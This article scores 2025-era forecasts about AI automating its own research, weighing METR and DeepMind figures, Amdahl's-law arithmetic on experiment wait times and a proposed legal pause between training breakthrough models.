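Davidad's guess in *2025 in AI predictions*, that the loop of self-improvement on algorithms would probably be closed by December 2026, is now due. The guess was wrong if a closed loop is, as it most naturally seems to be, one that no longer needs people. OpenAI's researchers still choose the directions, and METR found that AI couldn't yet do the most important work at Anthropic on its own. The guess was right if a closed loop only means that AI helps to find better algorithms, which then go into better AI. But that was probably already true when Davidad made the guess, and predicting that the loop would be closed by a particular month suggests that it hadn't closed yet.

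A third possible meaning is that the loop had become strong enough to sustain itself. A rough estimate by Cunningham and colleagues suggests it hadn't. Davidad said "probably", so one miss is only mild evidence that he was overconfident.

Ajeya Cotra's forecast is easier to score. Cotra gave a 10% chance that by the end of 2026 the leading company could fire its whole technical staff and slow down by less than a quarter. With less than four weeks left, the leading company almost certainly could not do this. Without technical staff, it would have nobody to guide agents on the tasks where they still need help, or to decide what to work on.

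By METR's estimate, taking AI away would slow Anthropic by 40%, if the pace is 2 with AI and 1.2 without it. Cotra's test is about taking the people away instead. While people and AI depend on each other, losing either could do great damage, so METR's estimate doesn't show that AI is already halfway to meeting Cotra's test.

Cotra had considered full automation unlikely, so its failure to arrive says little against the forecast.

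Some forecasts about progress toward automated research have done better. In 2025 Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher, predicted that models would work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 meets that standard if success half the time is enough, though the time horizons METR measured that spring at 80% reliability were much shorter. Taylor Lunt predicted that AI won't be meaningfully improving itself by the end of 2027. That deadline is still a year away, but METR's findings at Anthropic already count against the prediction.

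### How each side reads the same figures

Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report that some observers take AI's growing role in research as evidence that full automation is coming. People who find foom plausible expect AI to soon take over the work behind the 88% of DeepMind's code changes that needed human steering. A skeptic can take the same number as a sign that AI is good at the easy parts of research and that the hard parts remain.

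A believer might not find DeepMind's steady index reassuring, because the pace of research could change only moderately for years and then leap. If a project would take 100 days of human work and AI does 90% of that work in almost no time, the project takes ten days. If AI does 99%, it takes one. The last few percent of automation therefore add more speed than everything before them.

Now suppose that people work for only 60 of the 100 days and spend the other 40 waiting for experiments to run. If AI does 90% of the human work, the project takes 46 days. At 99% it takes just under 41, and with full automation it still takes 40. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a computer science rule that the parts of a process that can't be sped up limit how fast the whole can go. 凤凰网 presents it as one of three barriers to an intelligence explosion, along with the growing difficulty of finding improvements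 and AI's need for quick, cheap ways to check its results.

TasteVal matters to this dispute because choosing better experiments would shorten the wait. A multiplier of 2.3 would cut the 40-day wait to about 17 days, and the whole project would take a little over 23 days if AI also did 90% of the human work. If the multiplier kept doubling every three months for another year, it would reach about 37, cutting the wait to roughly a day. A believer can see this as a way around the shortage of chips.

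A skeptic can answer that the trend is less than a year old, that it comes from small experiments with clear scores, and that the final scores haven't been improving faster. Choosing experiments well also doesn't shorten the last step of building a new model, a large training run that can take months.

Some company leaders are worried enough about the possibility of runaway AI development to ask for laws that would slow it. The day after Kavukcuoglu's interview appeared, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that Congress make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a newly trained breakthrough model to develop the next one. The wait would slow development most if AI had become the main source of new ideas, and much less if chips and training time already limited progress.
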